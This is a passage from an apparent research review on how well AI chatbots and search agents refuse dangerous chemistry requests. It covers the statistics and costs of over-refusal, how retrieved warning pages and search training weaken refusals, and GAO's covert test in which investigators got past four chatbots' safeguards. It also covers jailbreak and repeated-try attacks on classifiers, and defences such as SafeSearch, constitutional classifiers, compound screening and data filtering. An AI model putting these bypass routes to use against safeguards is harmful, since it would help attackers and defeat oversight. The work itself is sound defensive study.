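The researchers think a page on the subject makes the model more likely to draw on what it already knows, regardless of the page's stance. They examined cases from two Qwen models in which a warning page had raised the score. The answers averaged more than 4, but the pages scored only about 2 when GPT-4o graded them as if they were answers. About 90% of the three-word sequences in the answers did not appear on the page. In most of these cases, the wording was closer to what the same model wrote with its refusals disabled and no page to read.

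The researchers also replaced the words that identified the harmful subject in the warning pages with neutral ones, but kept the warnings. The smaller Qwen model had an 83% chance of opening with a refusal when it saw no page, 18% with the original warning page and 65% with the rewritten one. For the larger model, the figures were 92%, 30% and 81%. Removing the subject made the warning page lower the chance of refusal much less, which suggests that the subject triggers the effect. The experiment used requests for which warning pages had already raised compliance, so the figures help explain the effect but exaggerate its usual size.

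When six of the models read 400-word summaries instead of full pages, about two thirds of the rise remained. When they read only the five passages most relevant to the request, almost all of it remained. Newer search tools that filter their results to keep the useful parts would probably also keep the text that weakens refusals.

If this account is right, it complicates the comparison with a search engine. Someone who opened the same warning page in a browser would not find the harmful details there, because they came from the model's memory, though another page might contain them. In such a case, the model adds whatever information it supplies that the user could not easily have looked up.

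### Fetching the page before the request arrives

Nawal's team suspected that a model becomes less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has opened a page in response to it. They call this commitment bias. To test it, they first had the models open the page in response to a harmless instruction, then sent the harmful request in the next message. The average fell from 2.66 to 2.44, and seven of the eight models improved.

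To test whether an extra message helped merely by giving the model another chance to refuse, the researchers added a harmless greeting before the usual combined request. This produced only about a third of the improvement that came from separating the two steps. Adding more small talk between the page and the request made little further difference. Within the Qwen family, the benefit of separating the steps fell from 0.41 points in the smallest model to 0.21 in the largest, so commitment bias may matter less in more capable models.

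The separation also raised the models' accuracy on ordinary trivia questions from 69% to 85%. But it would be awkward to build into a search tool, because a model usually has to read the request before it can write a search query. It also did not solve the problem, since a score of 2.44 is still well above 1.80. Most of the effect remained even when the model had not committed to the harmful task.

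### Larger models and chemical requests

Nawal's team repeated the test with warning pages on six larger models, five of them closed. The table shows how much the average score changed when the model opened a warning page, compared with answering the request without one.

| Model | All requests except copyright | Chemical and biological requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | +0.09 | −0.12 |
| o4-mini | +0.07 | 0.00 |
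| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.07 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.22 | +0.31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.39 | +0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.61 | +0.41 |

GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude already refused nearly everything, and the web pages made almost no difference. None of the three became more compliant on chemical and biological requests, while the two Gemini models and DeepSeek-V3 became more compliant by 0.31 to 0.48 points. HarmBench has only 42 requests in this category, split between chemistry and biology, so small differences between models mean little. Still, the average for the eight open-weight models should not be applied to every chatbot with web search.

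These results may understate the effect on the larger models, because they were tested only with pages that opposed the request. Among the smaller models, helpful pages raised compliance considerably more than warnings did. Across pages of every stance, the eight smaller models averaged 2.51 on the chemical and biological requests, slightly below their overall average of 2.66. Individual models ranged from 1.51 for Phi-4-mini to 3.45 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

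The team left copyright out of the totals. On requests to reproduce protected text, warning pages made four of the six larger models much less compliant, by 1.75 to 3.38 points. The researchers attribute this to the pages' focus on enforcement, with little about the work itself. Similarly, the Carnegie Mellon agent refused some requests only after its search returned more information about the substance. Retrieved text can evidently make a model either more or less compliant, and a test that uses one kind of page will miss one of these effects.

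A real search agent can also decline to search. When Nawal's team gave 11 models an optional web tool and told them to consult the web, the smallest Qwen opened a page for 85% of the harmful requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 27% and o4-mini for 1.4%. If a warning page raised Claude's score by 0.07 on average and Claude opened a page for only 27% of requests, the overall change would be about 0.02. This estimate is crude, since a model probably searches most readily on the requests it is most inclined to answer. But the main experiment always supplied a suitable page, so it shows the effect of a page after most of the opportunities to refuse have passed.

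An AI judge, GPT-4o, assigned all of these scores. Two graduate students in language technology rescored 400 answers without seeing GPT-4o's marks, and their agreement with it was good but far from perfect. A second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on whether an answer was harmful 92% of the time. This agreement makes the comparisons between conditions fairly trustworthy, but it doesn't show whether the chemistry in a compliant answer was correct.

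### Training a model to search

Developers can train a model to search well by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds, usually by answering a factual question correctly. The model often earns this reward by searching but never by refusing, so the training might weaken refusals the model learned earlier.

Zhan and colleagues compared small open-weight models on their own with a simple system that always retrieved pages about the user's request, and with an agent that decided whether to search. They then trained two of the agents on about 79,000 factual questions. The figures below are the percentage of harmful answers to 313 requests in StrongREJECT, a standard set of plainly worded harmful requests.

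| Model | Alone | Always retrieves | Search agent | Agent after search training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 31.3 | 70.4 | 52.7 | 63.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.3 | 51.0 | 27.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 8.8 | 17.3 | 7.9 | – |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B | 1.9 | 11.4 | 11.2 | – |

Forcing the model to search every time was worse than letting it choose, especially for the Qwen models. This would be expected if the retrieved text weakens refusals, because an agent that doesn't search never reads that text. The 14-billion-parameter agent was no more harmful than the same model without search, so a search tool didn't make every small model more harmful.

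Training then made both agents more harmful and made them search more often, including with queries that an AI judge considered unsafe. Zhan's team found that answers tended to be most harmful when the agent had made an unsafe query and least harmful when it hadn't searched. This doesn't prove that searching caused the harm, because a model that is already willing to help is more likely to write both unsafe queries and harmful answers.

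The increase in the table came from training with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The team also trained the 7-billion-parameter agent with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. This training also rewarded only factual accuracy, but the rate of harmful answers fell from 27.3% in the untrained agent to 20.0%. The GRPO training included a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, which may have preserved its refusals. The paper's broad claim that training for usefulness makes search agents more harmful holds for only one of the two algorithms.

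Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Is Unsafe*, also used PPO and found little loss of refusal. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a small Llama model, then gave them 299 harmful requests and scored the responses on a scale where 100 is the strongest refusal. With a local copy of Wikipedia, Qwen scored 91.8 before training and 92.5 after, and Llama scored 96.2 before and 97.1 after. With live web search, Qwen scored slightly lower after training (91.1) than before (95.8).

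The trained Qwen often refused and then searched for something harmless. When asked how to launder money, for example, it looked up the legal consequences. But about a fifth of its queries were harmful, usually because its first query repeated the user's request. The refusals were also fragile, because deliberate attacks moved the scores up to 60% of the way towards those of models that had never learned to refuse.

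The two teams used different requests, instructions and scoring methods, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. It seems that search training can erode refusals, depending on details that developers control.

### Rewarding safety and usefulness together

Zhan's team then developed SafeSearch, a training method that rewards both correct answers and safe ones. They mixed the factual questions with about 12,000 harmful requests. The model still earned a reward for answering a factual question correctly. For harmful requests, an AI judge gave an unsafe answer −1.5 and a safe one between 1 and 4, depending on how helpful it was, so a bare refusal would earn less than one that explained the law or suggested a safer alternative.

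The judge also scored each search query, giving a safe one +1 and an unsafe one −3.5. Later queries counted for slightly less than earlier ones. In the PPO version, leaving aside small penalties for bad formatting, the reward for a harmful request was:

> Reward = 0.5 × (answer score + 0.01 × query score)

On the 7-billion-parameter model, SafeSearch cut harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 36.3% to 0.2%. It also cut them from 32.4% to 2.2% on a second collection of harmful requests, and from 87.3% to 1.9% on prompts written to defeat refusals. The agent did as well as before on three tests of factual questions. It was also much safer than the original model without search, which had given harmful answers to 14.3% of the StrongREJECT requests, so at least in this setting, a model can use search and still firmly refuse harmful requests.

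The query score has a tiny weight, but removing it raised the rate on StrongREJECT from 0.2% to 5.8%. One likely reason is that the model gets this part of the reward when it writes the query, so training can discourage a bad search directly.

Blocking unsafe queries in the agent trained only for usefulness did much less, lowering the rate from 36.3% to 31.1%. Removing unsafe pages lowered it only to 35.2%. That fits what Nawal's team found later, since a page can be harmless by itself and still make a harmful answer more likely.

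Part of the improvement came from searching less. On StrongREJECT, the agent trained only for usefulness searched the web on 68.6% of requests, and the SafeSearch agent on 4.9%. Little is lost by not searching when a request is plainly harmful, but more could be lost in dual-use chemistry, where a toxicologist with an innocent question might get an answer from memory when a current source would have been better. The factual tests wouldn't show this because they consist of trivia and puzzles that a model has no reason to refuse.

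SafeSearch also worked less well on the smaller model, where it cut the rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT to 15.0%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 48.9% of the prompts written to defeat refusals. The search tool used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which contains far less operational detail than the open web. The same kind of AI judge supplied the rewards and graded the final tests, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy that judge.

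### Newer models

The models in these experiments are older than the GPT-5 and GPT-6 models that Lee and colleagues tested in October 2026. Lee and colleagues mainly compared a model on its own to a complete science agent, which doesn't isolate the effect of search. But they also ran their automated attacker against two of the agents with the tools switched off.

With GPT-5.5, the attacker succeeded on 2% of requests against the model alone and on 56% against the agent Biomni. Turning off Biomni's tools raised the rate slightly, to 60%. In another agent, STELLA, turning off the external tools lowered the rate only from 54% to 52%. Results were similar with the newer GPT-6-Luna, where the attacker succeeded on 2% of requests against the model alone, 28% against Biomni, and 22% against Biomni without its tools.

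Most of the weakness in these agents remained without external tools, so search can't explain most of it. The agents' instructions and repeated calls to the model are more likely causes. Lee's team calls these tests exploratory, since removing a tool can disrupt the rest of an agent, and STELLA kept its code interpreter throughout. The team ran the tests only with the automated attacker, so the results are weak evidence of how the agents respond to a user who asks once and directly.

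GPT-6-Luna sometimes refused direct requests more often inside an agent than alone. It explicitly refused 46% of the time alone, and between 57% and 65% of the time inside three of the five agents. Inside DrugAgent, it refused only 9% of the time, but the judges rated only 1.3% of its answers there as harmful, compared with 2.7% for the model alone. The other answers may have been vague, incomplete or wrong. With each of the three older models that Lee's team compared, DrugAgent scored worse on a general science test than the model alone, so its low rate of harmful answers may be partly due to poor scientific ability. Lee's team warns that technical errors are unlikely to keep preventing harm as models improve.

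## How far refusals in chemistry depend on wording

The experiments on search mostly kept each request the same and changed what the model read before it answered. A real user can also change the request or send it again. How much either helps depends on whether the model has learned to recognise a dangerous chemical task however someone describes it, or mainly the words people usually use to ask for it.

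### What refusal training teaches

To teach a model to refuse, developers collect requests, decide which ones it should decline, and train it until it declines those and answers the others. The model learns features that the declined requests share, and the easiest to learn are superficial. Harmful requests written for training tend to name notorious substances and state a bad purpose. A model that reacted only to those two features would do well on most of these examples, and on any test that resembled them, without being able to tell what a procedure would produce.

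The Carnegie Mellon agent of 2023 refused two requests immediately because it recognised the names in them. Current models have learned to do more than recognise names, but wording still affects their refusals. Shao and colleagues also cite de Araujo and colleagues (2026), who found that models were more restrictive when a request was explicitly illegal.

Shao's team tested whether naming particular compounds changes how a small language model sorts requests. The model labeled each request by what the user wanted to do, such as learn about a compound or make it. Adding the names did not change the action, so the label should have stayed the same, but it changed in 379 of 3,328 cases (11.4%). After the team trained the model on examples of each kind of request, only two labels changed. Developers can therefore train away this sensitivity to names, at least in a narrow classifier and with the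 sentence patterns the team tested.

Unfamiliar phrasing caused trouble even when the compounds' names were hidden. The team tried a simple detector that represents the meaning of a request as a list of numbers. On 53 pairs of matching requests, one restricted and one harmless in each, it caught 44 of the restricted requests (83%) and wrongly flagged two of the harmless ones (4%). On requests with unfamiliar phrasing, it caught 31 of 58 restricted requests (53%) and wrongly flagged 22 of 197 harmless ones (11%). The detector had become worse at telling the two kinds of request apart, because false alarms should have fallen if it had only become more lenient. A chatbot is far more capable than this detector, so the results illustrate the problem but don't measure its size in chatbots.

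### One question about 300 compounds

In their audit of 22 models, Shao and colleagues kept the questions simple and varied the compound. They used 100 compounds from records of risky substances and 200 reference compounds from Tox21, a US government programme that screens chemicals for toxicity. Each reference compound had gone through at least six Tox21 tests without showing activity in any. People labelled the answers, whereas most of the search experiments relied on an AI judge.

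| Share of answers | Risk compounds | Reference compounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gave substantive operational assistance | 74.8% | 90.5% |
| Explicitly refused that request | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| Mentioned legal status when identifying the compound | 64.9% | 5.5% |
| Identified the chemical family | 70.4% | 90.8% |

The models refused 16 percentage points more often when the compound came from the risk group. But the gap in how often they mentioned a compound's legal status was 59 points, so they distinguished between the groups far more often than they acted on the difference.

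The first two rows don't have to add up to 100% because the team scored help and refusal separately. An answer could count as both if it declined and then helped anyway. This might happen because safety training can mainly affect the first few words of a reply, as earlier research cited by the team suggests. A few answers neither helped nor refused, and about 1% of answers about risk compounds were blank.

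Models that had mentioned a risk compound's legal status helped with it about as often as those that had not (73.2% against 77.8%). Shao's team calculated a 95% confidence interval for the difference that runs from 17 points less assistance to 8 points more, so the effect could be moderate or zero. The audit does make it unlikely that a model which knows a substance is controlled will usually refuse to help with it.

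One reason may be that the two questions came in separate conversations, so a model had no record of its earlier remark. What a model mentions also depends heavily on the question. In a smaller test, the team asked eight models about four compounds that the law lists as precursors (starting materials for controlled substances). When the team asked only what the compound was, 4 of 64 answers mentioned that it was a precursor. When the team asked about this directly, 44 of 64 did, so a model may leave out a legal status that it could have supplied. Only seven of those direct answers cited a legal framework that fitted the compound. Others named the wrong schedule, or said that the substance was toxic or corrosive, which is a separate matter from its legal status.

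The reference compounds also help test whether models refuse because of a molecule's structure. Half of them resembled something in the team's collection of risky compounds, and half did not. The models refused 5.4% of requests about the similar compounds and 6.8% of those about the dissimilar ones, so resemblance did not appear to trigger refusals. That was the right result for these harmless substances, but a model that doesn't react to structure may also fail to react to a newly invented compound that resembles a dangerous one.

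The collection behind the audit consists mostly of medicines and psychoactive substances, so the audit's figures don't measure help with chemical weapons, where developers have probably trained their models to be stricter. The 74.8% is also not a failure rate, because making medicines is part of pharmaceutical chemists' work and a model that helps with one may be behaving properly. The team reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, so some of the safeguards in the developers' own apps may not have applied.

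### Four chatbots in a covert test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, ran a test closer to real misuse and described it in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, released in November 2026. After discussions with experts, GAO investigators chose two scenarios, a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. They randomly assigned each of the four most used AI platforms as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to one of the scenarios. The companies did not know about the test while it was going on.

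All four platforms produced information that could help someone carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Every platform also sometimes denied requests, removed information or suspended the account. GAO says its investigators got past these safeguards with "common safeguard-bypassing techniques", which it does not describe. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), the agency withheld its prompts for safety reasons. That was sensible, but outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the success came from wording and how much from persistence.

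The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that one expert commanded a bomb squad at a big-city fire department. The investigators did not test every step, and some details were wrong. *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) mentions a map with roads in the wrong places.

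Each platform was tested once, on a single scenario. Kevin Walsh, who directs information technology and cybersecurity work at GAO, said that this was not a statistically significant sample, and the agency won't reveal which platform produced which plan. The test therefore gives no failure rate or ranking. It does show that determined people could get through the safeguards of four popular products in the spring of 2026. Neither scenario involved a chemical weapon, but the two bomb tests are at least close to the subject because making explosives is chemistry.

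Walsh also said that one of the companies had told GAO how its model handled more than 300 of the agency's prompts. By the company's count, the model gave harmless answers to a third, refused a third, and steered the user towards something less harmful in the rest. FedScoop quotes his comment that this was "almost showing off their safeguards". None of these categories covers harmful answers, yet the investigators got what they were after. The company may have counted some of the useful answers as harmless, or there may have been too few to change the rounded figures. Either way, a tally of how a model handled each prompt can look reassuring even though the user succeeded.

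GAO reported little about how the plans compared with public sources. In its summary of the test, GAO concedes that the information "wasn't new" but maintains that the platforms turned it into workable plans within hours, when this would otherwise have taken weeks or months. If so, the platforms' contribution was to select and assemble information, which supports the guidance view. But the companies objected that the test had no control group to show whether a search engine would have found the same material, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), which relays reporting by MS NOW. Without a control group, the figure of weeks or months is an estimate rather than a measured baseline for search.

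The companies made other points in reply:

- Anthropic did not dispute that "a determined tester can get harmful content" from its system. It said that it designs its safeguards on the assumption that any single one can fail. It also objected to the comparison between models.
- OpenAI said that the investigators had used an older version of ChatGPT, and Google likewise said that the test involved earlier models.
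- SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, noted that GAO had used a paid American account, which it considers lower in risk and moderates under different rules.

All four said they had strengthened their safeguards since the test. That is plausible, but only repeating the test would show by how much. SpaceXAI's reply also implies that, on at least one platform, whether a request gets past the safeguards depends on who is asking as well as on the wording.

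### Asking more than once

A user with 300 prompts to spend doesn't need a model that usually fails to refuse. Let *r* be the share of requests that a model refuses and *n* the number of times the user tries. If every try were independent of the others, then:

> Chance of at least one answer = 1 − rⁿ

If a model refuses 95% of requests, a user who tries 20 times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). The table gives the same calculation for other refusal rates.

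| Refusal rate | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 23% | 64% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

By this calculation, a user would need about five times as many tries to get an answer from a model that refuses 99% of the time as from one that refuses 95% of the time. This difference matters a great deal when a user is persistent, though it looks small on a test that uses each question only once.

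Real tries are not independent, however, so the true figure could be well above or below 64%. One reason is that a model refuses some requests more firmly than others. Suppose it always refuses half of the requests in a test and refuses the other half 90% of the time. Its average refusal rate is still 95%, but the average chance of getting at least one answer by sending the same request 20 times is 44%, because the chance is zero for the first half and 88% for the second. At the extreme, the model always refuses 95 requests in 100 and always answers the other five, so repetition achieves nothing. Whenever refusal rates vary between requests and the user keeps sending the same one, the formula overestimates the average chance of getting an answer.

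Users can also adjust their request after reading each reply, which makes later tries more likely to succeed than earlier ones. The automated attacker that Lee and colleagues used worked this way. It rarely succeeded against GPT-5.5 alone but often did when the same model ran inside a science agent. So rewording doesn't always work against a recent model, and how well it works depends on the software around the model. If all the tries are in one conversation, the model's input also includes its earlier refusals, which could make it more or less cautious.

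The developer may also monitor requests and suspend the account, which would end the series, so the tries aren't independent. If each refused request carries a 5% risk that the developer closes the account, the chance of an answer within 20 tries falls from 64% to 45%. With a 20% risk, it falls to 21%. These calculations assume that the user can't open another account, and they don't apply to an open-weight model running at home. A suspension can also come too late, as in GAO's test, where one platform locked the investigators' account only after it had given them the information, Raw Story reports.

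A single answer may not be enough either. If a project needed five separate pieces of help, and the user had a 64% chance of getting each one within 20 tries, the chance of getting all five would be about 11%. With 100 tries for each piece, it would be 97%. OpenAI's argument that a long project gives its safeguards many chances to interfere relies on this arithmetic, so it depends on keeping the number of tries low. The user must also recognise which answers are correct, and a novice often can't.

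For these reasons, researchers can't calculate the risk from persistent users by putting a published refusal rate into the formula. They have to measure it by letting testers try repeatedly. Shao's team asked each model each question once per compound, so the audit doesn't show what a second or twentieth try would have produced. Lee's team sent each direct request three times, which is a little closer to how a determined person behaves.

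### Refusing legitimate chemists

Developers could make models refuse more requests, but this would mostly hinder innocent people, who send nearly all of them. Suppose a model receives a million requests for practical help with chemistry, 100 of them from people who mean harm. At the audit's rates, it would explicitly refuse about 22 of those 100 and about 61,000 of the others. The 61,000 figure is probably too low because it assumes every innocent request concerns a reference compound. Many chemists work on the medicines in the risk group, where refusals were more common.

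A test that includes only dangerous requests can't detect this kind of error, because a model that refused everything would get the best possible score. The benchmark onepot-Bench 0 guards against this by treating total refusal as a failure. Shao and colleagues guarded against it by including harmless controls when they tested three general safety classifiers made by other organisations. They made the same request about each of 13 risk compounds and 13 controls, then repeated it under 16 conditions that changed its form but not the compound or the task. A useful classifier would block far more of the requests about risk compounds than of those about controls.

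| Classifier | Blocked, risk compounds | Blocked, harmless controls |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 26.0% | 34.1% |
| B | 9.1% | 7.2% |
| C | 1.0% | 1.0% |

None of the three did. A blocked harmless requests even more often than risky ones, although it looks like the best safeguard if you see only the first column. It seems to have reacted to the form of the request. It blocked every request in both groups after one kind of rewriting, and all but one of the 13 harmless requests after another. Such a filter could constantly block a legitimate chemist who writes in an unusual way. The sample is small, and the results hold only for the instructions and input formats that the team used, so the safeguards might have performed better in another set-up.

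Classifier B behaved very differently depending on the set-up. In this test it let through more than 90% of both groups. In a second experiment, with 90 conditions, 12 risk compounds and six harmless ones of similar structure, it blocked most kinds of request whichever group the compound came from. Under three related conditions, it blocked all 72 requests about risk compounds and all 36 about the harmless ones. It did not reliably separate dangerous compounds from safe ones in either experiment.

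Better instructions can reduce one of the two errors while increasing the other. In another comparison, Shao's team asked a model to sort 160 requests by purpose, first with a plain prompt and then with a more structured one. With the structured prompt, the model recognised 95% of requests to make or alter a compound, up from 75%, but only 65% of purely descriptive requests, down from 95%. Some of its mistakes on descriptive requests would have blocked people who only wanted to know what a substance does.

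Relying on wording can lead a model to refuse an innocent question because it contains an alarming term, or to answer a dangerous one because a bland description hides what the user intends to make. A chemist who is mistakenly refused can explain the purpose of the work and try again, but the model has no way to check the explanation.

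## Whether other safeguards catch what refusals miss

A chatbot's decision to refuse is based on little more than the conversation. Other safeguards can use different evidence, such as the finished answer, an official register of compounds, an account's history or a customer's order to a laboratory. One of them may still stop a request that the chatbot did not refuse, unless they all share the same weakness.

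### Classifiers on requests and answers

In January 2025, Anthropic researchers published *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which tested classifiers on the subject of chemical weapons. The researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what they should block, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model wrote many requests and answers to illustrate these rules, and the researchers trained two classifiers on them. One reads the user's request. The other scores the answer as the main model writes it and can cut it off partway through.

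The team then assembled jailbreaks aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons, keeping only those that worked on a model with no refusal training. Jailbreaks that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training succeeded 86% of the time against refusal training alone, but less than 5% of the time with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers led to about 19 more refusals, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The rise in mistaken refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions.

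About 183 people tested an earlier version, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to extract answers to ten questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. None of them found a method that worked on all ten, but this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the testers' prompts, 16% succeeded against a model with no safeguards and 14% against one with refusal training. Adding the classifier on requests lowered the figure to 2%, and adding the one on answers lowered it to 0.5%, so the classifiers stopped nearly all the prompts that had succeeded despite refusal training. Most of the prompts failed even against the model with no safeguards, probably because the testers had altered their questions so much that the answers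 were no longer what they wanted.

The team argues that partial protection adds up over a long project. Its most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting such an answer at each step, the chance of succeeding at all ten steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation treats the steps as independent and ignores the possibility that the attacker could find some of the missing steps with a search engine.

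*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's newer design. The old answer classifier read each answer in isolation, so it could miss one that was harmful only in light of the request. The new classifier reads the request and answer together. To save computing, the system first checks every exchange with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already produces as it writes. The probe passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a full classifier.

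Paid testers attacked the old design and three successive new ones. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Old design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
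| Request and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system needs far less compute. It is less certain that the system is also harder to break, because testers found only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the old design's rate, they would have found three or four on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The team also changed the questions and payments between rounds, which makes the rates harder to compare. The paper contrasts the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but the team's rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for little of that drop.

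No tester found a method that got past the final system on all eight questions. Experts outside the reward programme found such methods for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

Evading the classifiers can also make the model less competent. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions using two of the strategies that worked against the old design, its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. A novice who gets an answer this way is more likely to get a wrong one and may be unable to tell. The team expects attackers to find strategies that reduce the model's performance less.

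It is unclear how well these results carry over to a model with web search. Sharma's team tested a chatbot with preset questions and left open whether the results hold in other settings. Cunningham's team used the same procedure. In principle, search should be less of a problem for a classifier that checks the answer than for refusal training, because the classifier can block a dangerous passage whether it came from the model's training or from a web page.

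The length of the input may be a bigger problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short texts did not generalise to long ones, and a search agent that has opened ten pages has a very long input. Cunningham's team cut conversations to 20,000 tokens (roughly 15,000 words) when comparing probes, and a long search session could easily exceed that.

These classifiers also don't account for what is already public. Sharma's team graded each answer against what an unguarded model would have written, and acknowledges that it was difficult to separate harmless knowledge from information that would make a person more capable this way. The fall from 86% to under 5% therefore measures how much the classifiers block. They may reduce uplift by much less if the user can find the blocked information with a search engine.

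Their scope is also narrow. A constitution about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would probably not cover the bomb and power-grid scenarios in the GAO's covert test. It would probably also not cover most of the medicines and psychoactive drugs in the audit by Shao and colleagues, where Claude models gave operational assistance 94% to 100% of the time.

### Screening the compound and the action

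ChemGuard-MS, the screening system built by Shao's team, is meant for those drugs as well as for toxic chemicals. It judges the requested action separately from the compound. A small language model labels the action after reading two phrasings of each request, in case one is misleading. To assess the compound, the software checks registries and structural similarity, compares the compound's physical properties with those of known controlled substances, and predicts whether it would act on any of 12 targets in the human body.

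The software treats a request as description or protection only if both phrasings get one of those labels. It blocks the request if either phrasing looks like an attempt to make or acquire a flagged compound. It holds the request for review if the compound isn't flagged but the evidence about it is incomplete, or if the two phrasings get conflicting labels. It allows all other requests.

Shao and colleagues tested these rules on 82 compounds that the US government began controlling after 2016 and on 410 reference compounds. They combined each compound with the same 64 request templates.

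| Request | Blocked | Held for review | Allowed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Make or acquire a risk compound | 93.9% | 6.1% | 0% |
| Make or acquire a reference compound | 4.1% | 21.0% | 74.9% |
| Describe any compound | 0.6% | 2.8% | 96.6% |
| Protect people from any compound | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Most of the delays for reference compounds came from incomplete records. The system's molecular scores wrongly flagged only 17 of the 410 compounds, while another 86 needed a check of their identity or sources. Better records could clear many of those 86 without letting any more dangerous requests through. Until then, about one in five practical requests about a reference compound would have to wait for review, and whoever deploys the system would have to choose the reviewers.

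The 93.9% depends heavily on the official list, which helped to flag 59 of the 77 risk compounds that the system blocked. New compounds are harder to flag because they aren't on any list yet. To measure this, the team went back through dated decisions to control substances and screened each substance using only the compounds controlled before it. In 107 cases, enough earlier compounds existed for comparison. Similarity in structure and properties flagged 57 of the 58 compounds whose molecular framework was already on record, but only 33 of the 49 with a new framework. Adding the predictions about targets in the body lowered the total flagged from 90 to 89.

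In this historical version, every practical request that the software didn't block went to review, so no risky request got through without review, and neither did any request about reference compounds. Review can compensate for a weak molecular check, but it makes everyone wait. That would be tolerable in a laboratory that handles a few unusual orders, but unworkable in a public chatbot.

Web search should not affect the software's decision as long as it classifies the user's request and not the pages retrieved. A search agent is harder to screen because it works in many steps, and the compound or the action may become clear only after several. A user who asks for help with a failed procedure may never name the compound. The rules would presumably send that request to review, along with many similar but innocent ones.

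The system may be most useful as a safeguard on laboratory equipment, where it can hold an order before a machine carries it out. In a simulation using all 37,392 test requests, it withheld every tool call it should have. It has not yet been tested with live equipment. The test compounds came from decisions about controlled substances, so the results are better evidence about drugs than about chemical weapons.

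### Removing knowledge from the training data

Filtering training data changes the model itself, while classifiers and screening software protect it only as long as somebody runs them. For *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and their colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a long list of keywords. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of them in the last phase of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did about as well on unrelated subjects as those trained on ordinary data.

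The main advantage of filtering is that it is hard to undo. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and a few hundred steps can undo most other built-in safeguards. The filtered models still performed poorly on questions about biological threats after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood.

The researchers also wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered the questions well, as did the unfiltered ones. A search tool also adds text to the prompt, so it can supply the information that filtering removed. Circuit breaking, the later training step meant to interrupt harmful output, largely stopped models from using the abstract to answer. But none of the safeguards worked when the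 researchers both trained the models further and supplied the abstract.

In a footnote, *Deep Ignorance* points out that a model attacked in this way probably offers limited uplift, because the person could have used the search tool directly. That is a fair reading of this experiment, since the team designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract. The test is less informative about the guidance view, which concerns models that adapt what they read to a user's problem. A filtered model might be worse at that because it lacks the background knowledge, but a multiple-choice test with the answer in the prompt can't show whether it is.

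Filtering could still reduce one of the risks that search creates. In experiments by Nawal's team, pages that only warned against an act led models to supply harmful details, apparently from memory. A model that never learned those details could not supply them from memory. It could still repeat or summarise dangerous material on a page, but in that respect it would be closer to an ordinary search engine.

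All of this evidence concerns biology. The nearest equivalent in chemistry is Campbell and colleagues' work on models that predict molecular properties. A keyword filter would probably be less precise in chemistry. "Pathogen" is a reasonable sign that a document concerns disease, but "chlorine" appears in texts about swimming pools, plastics and drinking water. Removing every text that mentions it would also remove a lot of ordinary chemistry and safety advice from the model's training data.

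### Monitoring accounts and vetting users

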